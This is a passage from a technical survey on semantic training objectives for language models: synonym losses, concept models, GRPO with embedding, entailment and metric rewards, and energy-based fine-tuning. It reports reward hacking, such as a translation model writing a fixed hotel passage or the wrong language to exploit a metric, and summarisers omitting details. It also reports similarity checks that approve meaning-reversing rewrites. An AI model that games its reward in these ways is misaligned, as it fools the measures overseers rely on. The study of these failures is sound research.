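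The gradient shows what this does to each word. Let $z_v$ be the model's raw score for word $v$. Raising $z_v$ changes the probability of word $t$ at the rate $p_t(\mathbb{1}[t=v]-p_v)$. Summing over the set gives $\partial S/\partial z_v=p_v(\mathbb{1}[v\in T]-S)$, and therefore

$$-\frac{\partial(-\log S)}{\partial z_v}=\begin{cases}p_v\,\dfrac{1-S}{S} & \text{if } v\in T,\\[2mm] -p_v & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

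Iyer and colleagues use a different formula. They average the log probabilities of the words in the set, $-\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\log p_t$, and the push on a word in the set becomes $1/|T|-p_v$. The table compares the pushes on the raw scores when the text has "called":

| Loss | called | phoned | rang | All other words together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | +0.88 | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.75 |
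| Log of the sum (Zhang and colleagues, $\lambda=1$) | +0.38 | +0.19 | +0.19 | −0.75 |
| Average of the logs (Iyer and colleagues) | +0.21 | +0.27 | +0.27 | −0.75 |

The three losses treat every word outside the set the same way, and differ only in how they divide the upward push among the words in the set. With the log of the sum, each word in the set gets a push in proportion to the probability it already has. This loss depends only on the set's total probability. It would still be 2 bits if "called" had 0.23 and the other two words 0.01 each, so moving probability from one synonym to another doesn't reduce it. At $\lambda=1$, the choice of wording therefore depends on which synonyms the model already makes more probable.

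The average-of-logs loss does depend on how probability is divided among the words in the set, and is lowest when they are all equally likely. This is a problem if the set is poorly chosen. If "cake", "pie" and "cookie" form a set, as in Iyer and colleagues' example of synonyms, the loss trains the model to give each a probability of 1/3, even in a recipe for a cake. The log-of-sum loss causes less trouble here because it barely raises the probability of a listed word to which the model gives a very low probability. *Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) derives both formulas and ordinary cross-entropy as special cases of a more general loss.

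### Where the synonyms come from

Zhang and colleagues draw synonyms from the models' own predictions. They first select the nouns, verbs and adjectives that are whole words and single tokens, which make up about 24% of all tokens. At each one, they take the model's 100 most likely predictions and discard word fragments, which leaves 91 to 95 candidates on average.

They then filter the candidates in one of two ways. In the first, they keep up to ten candidates that are the same part of speech as the original word and whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 with that word's embedding. In the second, they give the sentence and the candidates to the instruction-tuned version of the same model and ask which ones could replace the original word.

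The embedding method found an average of six to eight synonyms per word in every model. Prompting found between two and seven, depending on the model. Falcon 3 1B, one of the smallest models, returned an empty list for about two thirds of the words.

The concept loss switches off as a safeguard when the set has more than 60% of the probability. This happened less than 1% of the time, so even with several synonyms in the set, most of the model's probability was usually on other words.

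### What the concept loss changed

Zhang and colleagues trained nine base models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, for five passes over 8,000 passages of web text. That is about two million tokens, a tiny amount compared with the models' original training data. The researchers compared the concept loss with ordinary training on the same passages and with two other controls. One replaced each synonym set with random words. The other kept the ordinary loss but added four copies of each passage with synonyms swapped in.

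Their main test used nine datasets in which people had rated how similar two sentences are. The researchers averaged a model's internal vectors over each sentence, took the cosine between the two averages, and measured how closely the ranking of pairs by cosine matched the ranking by human rating. A perfect match would score 100. With sets from the embedding method and $\lambda=1$, the concept loss beat ordinary training in all nine models, by 0.5 to 4.3 points (1.6 on average). Random sets at the same weight lowered the score by 4 to 25 points, so loosening the target alone does not explain the gain.

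On 15 other tasks that use embeddings, such as sorting texts by topic, the average gain was 1.4 points. But these gains disappeared when Zhang and colleagues gave all the models a second round of training made for embeddings. This contrastive training pulls a sentence's vector towards that of a sentence it entails and away from that of one it contradicts. The similarity scores of the smallest model in each family show the effect:

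| Model | Contrastive training | Ordinary loss | Concept loss | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Before | 54.2 | 55.1 | 46.8 |
| | After | 80.5 | 80.5 | 80.4 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | Before | 44.2 | 48.5 | 18.9 |
| | After | 80.1 | 79.8 | 79.9 |
| Falcon 3 1B | Before | 54.4 | 55.1 | 50.6 |
| | After | 75.1 | 75.3 | 75.4 |

Contrastive training is therefore the better way to get good sentence vectors, since it adds 20 points or more and even repairs the damage from random synonyms. To be worth using, the concept loss would have to improve what models predict or write.

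The effects there were small. Models trained with the concept loss did slightly better than ordinarily trained models on multiple-choice science questions, and no better on commonsense questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that science questions depend on the meanings of particular words, while commonsense questions depend on unstated expectations about how the world works. Perplexity over all tokens was 1 to 2 points higher than with ordinary training, and about the same as before any further training.

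Perplexity on the nouns, verbs and adjectives themselves fell, which is surprising for a loss that doesn't favour the reference word over its synonyms. A further control weakens this result as evidence that synonyms help. Zhang and colleagues kept the ordinary loss but gave these words five times the weight of other tokens, and perplexity on them fell even further than with the concept loss. The similarity scores, however, stayed below those of the concept loss.

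The amount of synonym training made little difference. Using the concept loss on one word per passage worked about as well on the similarity test as using it on all of them, and a quarter of the passages worked about as well as the full set, which helps when data are scarce. Training on 2,000 passages with one synonym set each can't teach a model much English vocabulary, so it more likely slightly changes how the model uses what it already knows about synonyms.

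### Synonyms or just more weight?

The knowledge gains could also come from putting more weight on content words. Zheng and Shani tested this in a larger follow-up to Zhang and colleagues' work. They built a fixed vocabulary of 9,061 concepts, each a list of words that share a meaning, and trained nine models to predict the right concept alongside the next token. They used a language model with about 120 billion parameters to check which candidate synonyms fit each sentence. It accepted "protection", "prevention" and "care" for "safety" in "practice the following sun safety tips". It rejected "security", which it had accepted in 22 of 25 sentences that contained "safety".

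Concept training beat ordinary training by 0.5 to 1.9 points on science questions, but again there was no consistent difference on commonsense questions. Zheng and Shani then replaced the concept loss with extra weight on the reference word at the same positions. In the three models they tried, this simpler method reached comparable scores on the science questions and the other benchmarks. The concept loss did, as expected, put more probability on synonyms than the extra weight did, and it also raised overall perplexity less. But there is little sign so far that the extra probability on synonyms makes a model better at anything else.

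The "sun safety" example also suggests that ordinary training suppresses synonyms less than a single update implies. The smallest Llama model initially gave "safety" and "protection" a probability of 32% each. After ordinary training on text that included this sentence, "safety" had 34% and "protection" 39%. With the concept loss, they had 26% and 42%. This is only one sentence, but it fits the earlier point that a model pools what it learns from similar contexts.

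### Synonyms and broader terms for nouns

Iyer and colleagues tried the idea earlier, on nouns only, with Llama 3 8B. They used about 8,000 sentences at a time from YouTube comments, arXiv abstracts and *New York Times* abstracts, collected after the model's release so that it could not have seen them. They tried both synonyms and hypernyms (more general terms, such as "dessert" for "cake"), taken either from the WordNet dictionary or from a language model that read the sentence. For each kind, they either used their averaged loss or kept the ordinary loss and added a copy of the sentence with each alternative noun substituted.

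The averaged loss made ordinary prediction much worse. With hypernyms and all three sources combined, perplexity on held-out text was 228 to 244, compared with 63 for ordinary training. Adding copies of sentences instead gave 56 to 64. Zheng and Shani point out that, for the noun itself, adding copies amounts to the same loss on average, so the even split between alternatives can't explain the whole gap.

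Iyer and colleagues also fine-tuned all their models on seven classification tasks, including spam detection and spotting logical fallacies, and concluded that the concept models did consistently better. Their results table supports this only weakly. It compares 32 concept models with 8 that had ordinary training, which gave the concept models four times as many chances to score well by luck. Even so, the best of each kind tied on hate speech at 90.5% and were almost level on fake news, at 71.8% and 71.3%. Among the models trained on the combined data, the best on SNLI, a test of entailment, had ordinary training and scored 87.2%, against 85.5% for the best concept model. Some concept models scored about 35% on SNLI, close to random guessing among its three answers, which suggests that the fine-tuning was unstable.

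### What a set of words cannot cover

All these losses work one position at a time, but many paraphrases change the structure of the sentence. "I had a call from my mother today" means much the same as "My mother called today", but the two differ from the first word, and "I" is not a synonym of "My". Teacher forcing then continues from "My", so the loss never scores the rest of the other version. A synonym set therefore covers only paraphrases that swap one word. Zhang and colleagues, like Zheng and Shani, require that word to be a single token. Iyer and colleagues can swap in a noun of several tokens, but the rest of the sentence must stay the same.

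Restricting synonym sets to content words leaves out many of the words and numbers that determine whether a text is faithful. "Not" and a year like 1932 have no synonym set, so the loss at those positions is ordinary cross-entropy, with the same weaknesses as before.

Antonyms are a more serious danger, because they tend to appear in the same contexts and can have similar embeddings. Suppose the text says that interest rates will "rise", and the model gives "rise" and "fall" a probability of 0.2 each and "increase" 0.1. If "fall" passes the similarity threshold, the push on its raw score is +0.2, where ordinary cross-entropy would give −0.2. Training on a true sentence would then make the opposite claim more likely. The log of the sum protects against wrong words only if the model already assigns them low probability, and here "fall" is as probable as "rise".

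It is unclear how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues had people spot-check the sets but give no error rate. A prompted model should exclude antonyms better than a similarity threshold, yet the two methods led to similar benchmark scores. Either antonyms are rare in the sets or the harm they do barely affects these scores. Zheng and Shani, who used a much stronger judge, still list some mistakes. For example, one target rewarded words about illumination in "light water reactor", where "light" distinguishes ordinary water from heavy water.

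Most importantly, none of the three experiments tested whether models write more faithfully. They measured sentence vectors, classification, the probabilities of given answers, and perplexity. Zhang and colleagues state that they did not study free generation. A model can match people's ratings of how similar two sentences are and still get a date wrong in a summary. All three experiments also applied the loss to already pretrained models. It is still untested whether the loss would help more during pretraining, or in fine-tuning on a few hundred reference answers, where the wording of each answer matters more.

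### Predicting a whole sentence at once

A more radical approach is to predict the meaning of the next sentence instead of its words. *Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) uses SONAR, an existing system that turns sentences in up to 200 languages into vectors. The model receives the vectors of the sentences so far and predicts the vector of the next one, which a decoder turns back into text. Since paraphrases should have similar vectors, "I had a call from my mother today" would count as nearly right when the reference is "My mother called today".

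The simplest way to train such a model is to minimise the squared distance between the predicted and the true vector. But the prediction with the lowest expected squared distance is the average of all the possible next vectors. If a story could continue with "She took the job" or "She turned it down", the average may correspond to neither. Barrault and colleagues therefore also tried diffusion, which produces one particular vector by gradually removing noise, and versions that divide the space into discrete codes.

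They compared these designs in models with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on about 1.3 trillion tokens, then scaled one up to 7 billion parameters and 2.7 trillion tokens. They tested the larger model on summarising texts and expanding summaries into longer texts. It outperformed existing language models of the same size in many languages it had not been trained on. Some of that advantage probably comes from SONAR, which already maps sentences from different languages into one space.

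With this approach, the loss no longer penalizes a change of wording, but it may barely penalize a change of date either if the sentences with 1923 and 1932 have almost the same vector. Cross-entropy would at least give a large loss whenever the model was confident in the wrong year.

Later work has partly returned to tokens. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) keeps next-token prediction and also trains the model to predict a learned code for each short chunk of text. The extra layers raised average benchmark scores by 0.2 to 0.8 points, though nothing requires the codes to represent meanings. *SONAR-LLM* keeps the sentence vectors of large concept models but drops the diffusion step and returns to likelihood training. Its models, with 39 million to 1.3 billion parameters, generated text of competitive quality.

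## Can a model be trained directly on a measure of meaning?

Synonym losses keep teacher forcing, so they never score a sentence the model wrote itself, and they give no credit to a paraphrase with a different structure. Reinforcement learning avoids both limits. The model writes a whole output, a scorer rates how close its meaning is to that of a target text, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. With this semantic reward, "I had a call from my mother today" can score almost as well as the target text, "My mother called today".

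### The expected reward

Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to an output $y$ for an input $x$, and let $R(x,y)$ be the reward. Training tries to maximise the expected reward,

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[R(x,y)]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y),$$

averaged over the training inputs.

Cross-entropy training works out how a small change in each weight would change the loss. That doesn't work for the score of a single text, because the scorer reads finished words. A tiny change in the weights shifts the probabilities of words slightly, but the text itself either stays the same or jumps to a different one, so the score has no useful slope. The sum in the formula does have a slope, but it runs over every possible text. The identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ gets round both problems:

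$$\nabla J=\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

This is the policy gradient again, for whole outputs instead of single tokens. It is an average over texts the model writes, so a few samples give a usable estimate. Because the reward enters only as a number, it can come from any program or from a person.

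Training on a reward also changes which model is optimal. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model matches the whole distribution of human text, while the expected reward is highest when the model always writes the top-scoring output. Most methods therefore subtract a penalty from the reward, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to that copy.

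### Group Relative Policy Optimization

The usual algorithm in recent work is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). According to *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026), it first appeared in DeepSeekMath in 2024, as a way to save memory compared with the older method PPO. PPO trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead compares several outputs for the same input. One training step goes like this:

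1. The model writes a group of $G$ outputs for one input.
2. The scorer gives each output a reward $R_i$.
3. Each reward becomes an "advantage", $A_i=(R_i-\text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$, where both statistics come from the group.
4. An update raises the probability of outputs with positive advantages and lowers that of outputs with negative ones, within limits.
5. The KL penalty pulls the model back towards the frozen copy.

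If a group of four outputs has rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6. The squared deviations are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05, so the standard deviation is 0.224.

| Reward | Deviation from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
| 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

The limits in step 4 come from clipping. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability of output $i$ under the updated model, divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The update maximises the average over the group of

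$$\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

minus the KL penalty. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a common choice, the best output in the table stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20%, and the worst stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. Some versions apply the ratio to each token separately.

The advantages depend only on the relative differences between rewards in the group. Rewards of 0.93, 0.91, 0.89 and 0.87 would produce the same advantages as those in the table, so GRPO can turn tiny differences in a similarity score into strong training signals, whether or not those differences reflect meaning. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with a pass-or-fail reward this happens whenever all the outputs succeed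 or all fail, and then only the KL penalty has any effect.

GRPO itself has no notion of meaning. That has to come from the scorer, and the common kinds of scorer have different blind spots:

| Reward | Compares the output with | Errors it often misses |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | A reference text | Negation, changed quantities, weakened obligations |
| Entailment | The source | Omissions, poor style, some unsupported details |
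| Learned translation metric | The source, a reference text or both | Wrong language, additions, omissions |
| Model judge | Whatever the instructions specify | Anything its instructions or inputs leave out |

### Embedding similarity

Wieting and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration in translation in *Beyond BLEU*. They trained small models with cross-entropy on 208,000 to 284,000 sentence pairs per language, then fine-tuned them on a mixture of that loss and a reward. The reward was the cosine similarity between the output and the reference text, multiplied by a penalty for differing from the reference in length. Without the penalty, the models learned to write long sentences with repeated words. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned other models using BLEU, which counts matching word sequences, as the reward.

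Translators then rated 200 sentences per language from 0 to 5 for how well they conveyed the reference:

| Translation into English from | Cross-entropy only | BLEU reward | Similarity reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Czech | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| German | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Turkish | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

The gains are small, and only the gain for Russian was statistically significant against cross-entropy alone. A 1 on this scale means the topic is right but the meaning is different, so most of these translations were poor. Still, the similarity reward raised BLEU more than the BLEU reward did. For German, BLEU rose from 27.5 to 28.6 with the similarity reward and to 27.9 with the BLEU reward. About 15% of pairs of candidate translations had the same BLEU score, which gives no direction for improvement, while only 1% had the same similarity score.

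This encoder averaged one vector per word piece, so it could not distinguish "The dog bit the man" from "The man bit the dog". Later encoders process the whole sentence, but they have related problems. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined a check meant to catch changes of meaning when an AI system rewrote instructions. The check raised an alarm when the cosine similarity fell below 0.60, but it caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of them replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96.

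A stricter threshold would not have fixed the check, and for GRPO only the ranking matters. People usually reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two, but they replace most of the words when they paraphrase it. When Frias compared pairs of this kind, every reversal outscored every faithful paraphrase in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder setup and task. With the amount of shared wording held equal, the two best encoders ranked the paraphrase above the reversal 79% to 90% of the time. So these encoders do represent the difference in meaning, but shared words can easily outweigh it. The deployed check did worst on changed quantities and on weakening "must" to "should", and somewhat better on negation. The test sets were small, with ten pairs per condition in the main one.

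*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using SONAR, the encoder behind large concept models. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence gave a similarity of 0.96. When one of the two sentences was negated, the similarity was 0.98. If similarity were the reward in a GRPO group of just these two, the negated sentence would have an advantage of +1 and the harmless rewording −1.

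The choice of encoder matters a good deal. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) lists similarity scores from three encoders for pairs of short medical phrases. "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" scored 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96. "Stage II cancer" and "Stage 2 cancer", which mean the same, scored 0.95, 0.97 and 0.92. Only the third encoder wrongly rated the contradictory pair as more similar than the equivalent pair.

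Embedding similarity can have these failures and still improve translation, because a weak translation model makes gross errors, such as leaving out the main verb or losing the topic, and the score detects those well. Models trained on the similarity reward were even more accurate on numbers than those trained on BLEU. As the model improves, a larger share of its remaining errors are probably single wrong words in otherwise correct sentences, which the score detects least reliably.

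Some recent work adjusts the score. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) gives no reward below a minimum similarity and stretches the rest of the scale, which leaves the ranking of outputs above the minimum unchanged. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) adds a separate point when the final answer exactly matches the correct one. Other work improves the encoder. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic contrasting sentences significantly improved an encoder's handling of negation.

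### Entailment by the source

A reward for similarity to a reference text also rewards any errors in that text. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) instead scores summaries of news articles against the articles themselves. The reward is a classifier's log probability that the article entails the summary, with a penalty for drifting from a model trained with cross-entropy.

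The dataset, XSum, uses the opening sentence of each BBC article as the reference summary and the rest as the source. Opening sentences often contain details that the rest doesn't repeat, so a model trained to reproduce them learns to add unsupported details. The results for the largest models, in percent, were:

| Summaries | Entailed, according to the classifier | Supported, according to people | Salient, according to people |
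|---|---|---|---|
| Reference texts | – | 23.6 | 62.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 63.9 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Cross-entropy on entailed examples only | 74.5 | 31.3 | 61.3 |
| Entailment reward | 94.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 |

The third row matters most for the case against cross-entropy. It shows the result of using the same classifier only to remove unfaithful examples from the training data. This helped a little, so the data was part of the problem. Using the classifier to reward the model's own summaries helped much more, doubling the share that people considered supported.

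Entailment only requires the summary to follow from the article, not to cover all of it, so leaving things out is a safe way to earn the reward. Summaries shrank from about 22 words to 18. Roit and colleagues examined 60 changes to summaries during training that altered the classifier's verdict, and in 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, such as the reason for an arrest. With large models, readers mostly liked the shorter summaries. A model with 220 million parameters exploited the reward more crudely, writing summaries half as long as the references.

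The gap between 94.7% and 56.6% is also large, though the human raters were told to reject a summary for any slight deviation. Of 39 summaries the raters found unsupported, 28 contained small additions such as names, numbers or job titles. One correctly gave a man's job title that the article never mentioned. The classifier may have accepted such details because it had learned them elsewhere.

Entailment models don't reliably fix the negation problem either. Frias tried one in place of the cosine check. It ranked faithful rewrites above unfaithful ones 83% of the time on the first set of examples, but only 53% on a separately written set, which is about chance. The second set had only 40 examples, so the true figure could be anywhere from 36% to 71%.

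### Learned metrics and universal translations

Translation researchers have long trained models to predict human ratings of translations. These learned metrics match human ratings more closely than BLEU does, which makes them attractive as rewards. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned translation models on each of six metrics to see what kind of translations each one rewards.

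With BLEURT as the reward for English to German, the model stopped translating and often wrote a clumsy German passage about a hotel with an excellent location and obliging staff, regardless of the source text. The two most frequent versions appeared 689 and 386 times, together over a third of the 3,003 test sentences. BLEURT rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. The passage scored 0.87 when the reference text was "123" and 0.90 when it was "a". A model trained with another metric, BARTScore, wrote "Mallorca!" over and over.

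Yan and colleagues traced the hotel passage to the training data, which contained many hotel reviews. The reviews made such sentences easy for the model to produce, and BLEURT happened to score them too highly. Both conditions were necessary, because training can only reinforce an output that the model sometimes writes.

Giving the ordinary token loss 40% to 60% of the weight fixed the collapse. Combining BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET, so that an output had to score well on both metrics, also worked, and it made the outputs as varied as the human references. COMET and a similar metric, UniTE, did not cause the collapse when used alone, though they lowered BLEU.

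Newer metrics have other weaknesses. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to translate among 101 languages without any reference translations. The reward came from MetricX, a leading metric that can score a translation against the source alone. But MetricX pays little attention to which language the translation is in. An English sentence that the model should have put into Chinese got a good score for its Korean translation. Training exploited this almost completely:

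| Reward | Output in the wrong language | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.7% | 83 |
| MetricX alone | 92.4% | 40 |
| MetricX and a language check | 4.0% | 79 |
| MetricX, a language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 |
| Human references | 0% | 62 |

The language check gives the lowest possible reward to output in the wrong language. Word alignment matches words in the source with words in the translation and lowers the reward when either side has many unmatched words, which discourages omissions and additions. With all three parts, the average BLEU score over 1,414 language pairs rose from 17.3 to 19.5. People also compared translations from before and after training. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the new translation in 42% of cases and found the two equally good in 34%. For English to Kannada, they preferred the new one in 51% and found the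 two equally good in 39%.

Liu and colleagues also tried using the reward without reinforcement learning. They sampled 32 translations per sentence, kept the one with the highest combined reward, and fine-tuned the model on these translations with cross-entropy. This raised BLEU to 18.8 and achieved about 70% of the full gain on that metric, but only a little over a third of the gain on the learned metrics. Choosing better targets for cross-entropy can therefore provide much of the benefit.

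MetricX, which they trained the model on, would have been a misleading guide for choosing settings. As they gave word alignment more weight, BLEU on the validation data rose from 12.9 to 19.7 while MetricX got worse, so selecting by MetricX would have picked the version with no word alignment. BLEU, a crude count of matching words, was more reliable here because the model had not trained on it.

When rewards are added together, one of them can dominate the sum. *MO-GRPO* (2025) found that a Llama model trained with ordinary GRPO on two rewards failed to write in Chinese about 70% of the time when asked to translate into it. Normalising each reward separately before adding them reduced this to 5.6%.

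### Model judges and functional tests

A language model can also act as the scorer, given instructions defining a faithful output. Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes GRPO training with both a learned metric and a judge model, DeepSeek-V3. The developers added a separate reward for key terms, which suggests that the two general scores didn't ensure correct terminology. They also penalised repetition, because outputs tended to become repetitive late in training.

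A judge that receives the output and a reference text but not the source can't check whether an extra detail is supported. A model trained on the judge's score may also learn to exploit it, as with other metrics, so a judge can be more useful outside training. Liu and colleagues used their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, only for testing. Its average rating rose from 57 to 67 out of 100, which is good evidence that the model had not merely learned to exploit MetricX.

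Computer code can be run, which allows a more direct test of meaning that has no equivalent for ordinary prose. *On-Policy Optimization with Group Equivalent Preference for Multi-Programming Language Understanding* (Wu, Ming and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to translate programs between languages, with a reward of 1 if the result had the right format, compiled and passed its unit tests, and 0 otherwise. Two programs with no line in common get the same reward if both pass. A program that passes can still fail on inputs that the tests don't cover, but a one-word change such as "withhold" to "administer" would usually change what the program does.

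### Energy-based fine-tuning

All these rewards reduce an output to a single number, and the model does best by always writing whatever scores highest. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) proposes energy-based fine-tuning, a semantic objective that still trains the model to match the whole distribution of human text.

A frozen copy of the starting model turns the context $c$ and a continuation $y$ into a long vector of features, $\phi_c(y)$, taken from its internal layers. The loss compares the average features of the model's own continuations with those of real ones:

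$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM}}=\mathbb{E}_{c}\Big\|\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi_\theta}[\phi_c(\hat y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[\phi_c(y)]\Big\|^2 .$$

Each context usually has only one real continuation, so nobody knows the second average. But replacing it with the features of that single continuation adds only a constant to the expected loss, which doesn't affect the gradient. Each sampled continuation $\hat y$ then gets the reward

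$$r(\hat y)=2\,\phi_c(\hat y)\cdot\phi_c(y)-2\,\phi_c(\hat y)\cdot\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi_\theta}[\phi_c(\tilde y)].$$

The first term rewards similarity to the real continuation. The second penalises similarity to the model's other continuations.

A story might continue with "She took the job" half the time and "She turned it down" the other half. Suppose these sentences have the features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and a vague sentence like "She thought about the job" lies between them, at $(0.71,0.71)$. Under a plain similarity reward, either definite sentence scores 0.5 on average and the vague one scores 0.71, so the model learns to write the vague one. Under feature matching, the target is the average of the two definite sentences' features, $(0.5,0.5)$. The loss is 0.09 if the model always writes the vague sentence, 0.5 if it always writes "She took the job", and zero if it writes each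 definite sentence half the time.

If the features are rich enough, only the true distribution has zero loss. The true distribution is also the only one with the lowest cross-entropy, so Jelassi and colleagues can add the two losses without conflict.

They compared their method with SFT and with reinforcement learning. The coding model had 1.5 billion parameters and the translation model about 1 billion. For reinforcement learning, the reward was passing unit tests in coding and BLEU in translation. These are the best results of each method, with COMET as the measure of translation quality:

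| Method | Coding accuracy | Coding loss | Translation quality | Translation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.484 | 0.338 | 0.644 | 1.870 |
| SFT | 0.483 | 0.289 | 0.717 | 1.782 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.535 | 0.774 | 0.697 | 2.454 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 0.548 | 0.207 | 0.725 | 1.670 |

The "loss" columns give cross-entropy on held-out text. Reinforcement learning raised it a lot, as expected of a method that concentrates on high-scoring outputs. Energy-based fine-tuning lowered it more than SFT did, even though SFT trains directly on that loss. The coding gains held in models of up to 7 billion parameters. On raw code without tests, where this kind of reinforcement learning is impossible, energy-based fine-tuning reached an accuracy of 0.548, compared with 0.504 for SFT.

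The comparison is limited evidence about semantic rewards, because the reinforcement learning baseline in translation was trained on BLEU, which measures surface form. Energy-based fine-tuning has not yet been compared with training on a reward like COMET or entailment. Reinforcement learning also nearly matched it in translation when both started from a model that had already had one pass of SFT, scoring 0.724 to energy-based fine-tuning's 0.734.

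Much of the gain may also come from scoring the model's own continuations rather than from capturing what they mean. Giving the feature network random weights, which contain no learned information about language, hurt results only modestly, and a larger feature network didn't help. The sampled continuations were only 8 tokens long, too short to contain most complete claims. Jelassi and colleagues describe the outputs as more semantically faithful, but they base this on selected examples, not a systematic check against sources.

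### Biased scores and weak starting models

Like cross-entropy, a semantic reward is only a proxy for meaning. Cross-entropy penalizes paraphrases, but this penalty is mostly noise that averages out as the data grow. A semantic scorer's errors are systematic, so if it overrates a hotel review once, it will do so every time, and further training makes the problem worse.

Suppose a model writes some degenerate text once in 1,000 tries, and the scorer gives it 0.95 while every proper answer gets 0.80. This error barely matters when the scorer is used to test finished models, since it raises the average score by only 0.00015. But it can ruin a model that is trained with the score as its reward. If training finds the best balance between the reward and a KL penalty, each output's original probability is multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescaled, where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the weight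 on the penalty. With $\beta=0.1$, the degenerate text becomes 4.5 times as likely relative to the proper answers, and still appears less than once in 200 tries. With $\beta=0.01$, the factor is about 3.3 million, and the model writes almost nothing else.

A strong penalty therefore limits reward hacking and real improvement in the same way. The remedies that worked for translation add a second source of information: a language check, a word alignment, another metric, or the ordinary token loss. Several of these partly restore the dependence on exact words that the semantic reward was supposed to remove.

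Reinforcement learning also needs a starting model that already produces good outputs often enough to be sampled. If a good output has a probability of one in a thousand, over 99% of groups of eight contain none, and in those groups GRPO only compares bad outputs with each other. This fits the failure in Turkish, where the starting model had the lowest BLEU score of the four and the similarity reward led to repetition. Wieting and colleagues suspected that their reward needs some minimum starting quality, and Roit and colleagues doubted that theirs would work as well without a strong initial summariser.

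Cross-entropy doesn't have this limitation, because teacher forcing trains on the reference text even if the model would never have written it. SFT can therefore supply the good outputs that sampling needs. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) adds the reference text to each GRPO group. If a reference with a reward of 1 joined the group of four in the table above, the mean would rise to 0.68, and the advantage of the second-best output would drop from 0.45 to 0.08. The model would then learn mainly from the best output and the reference. It would also have a good example to learn from even if all its own outputs were poor.

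## What does Direct Preference Optimization reward?

Training on a semantic reward requires a scorer and a continuing supply of new samples from the model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs neither during training. It uses a fixed set of preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. People can prefer an answer for what it means, so DPO may be able to train for meaning without a definition of it, depending on the pairs.

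### From preferences to a loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives DPO from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn a high reward. DPO combines these two stages into one loss.

The derivation starts with the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

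$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have equal rewards, people choose each one half the time. If the first answer's reward is higher by 1, they choose it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time.

RLHF then looks for the model $\pi$ with the highest expected reward, minus a KL penalty for drifting from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. One can rewrite this objective as

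$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r),$$

where

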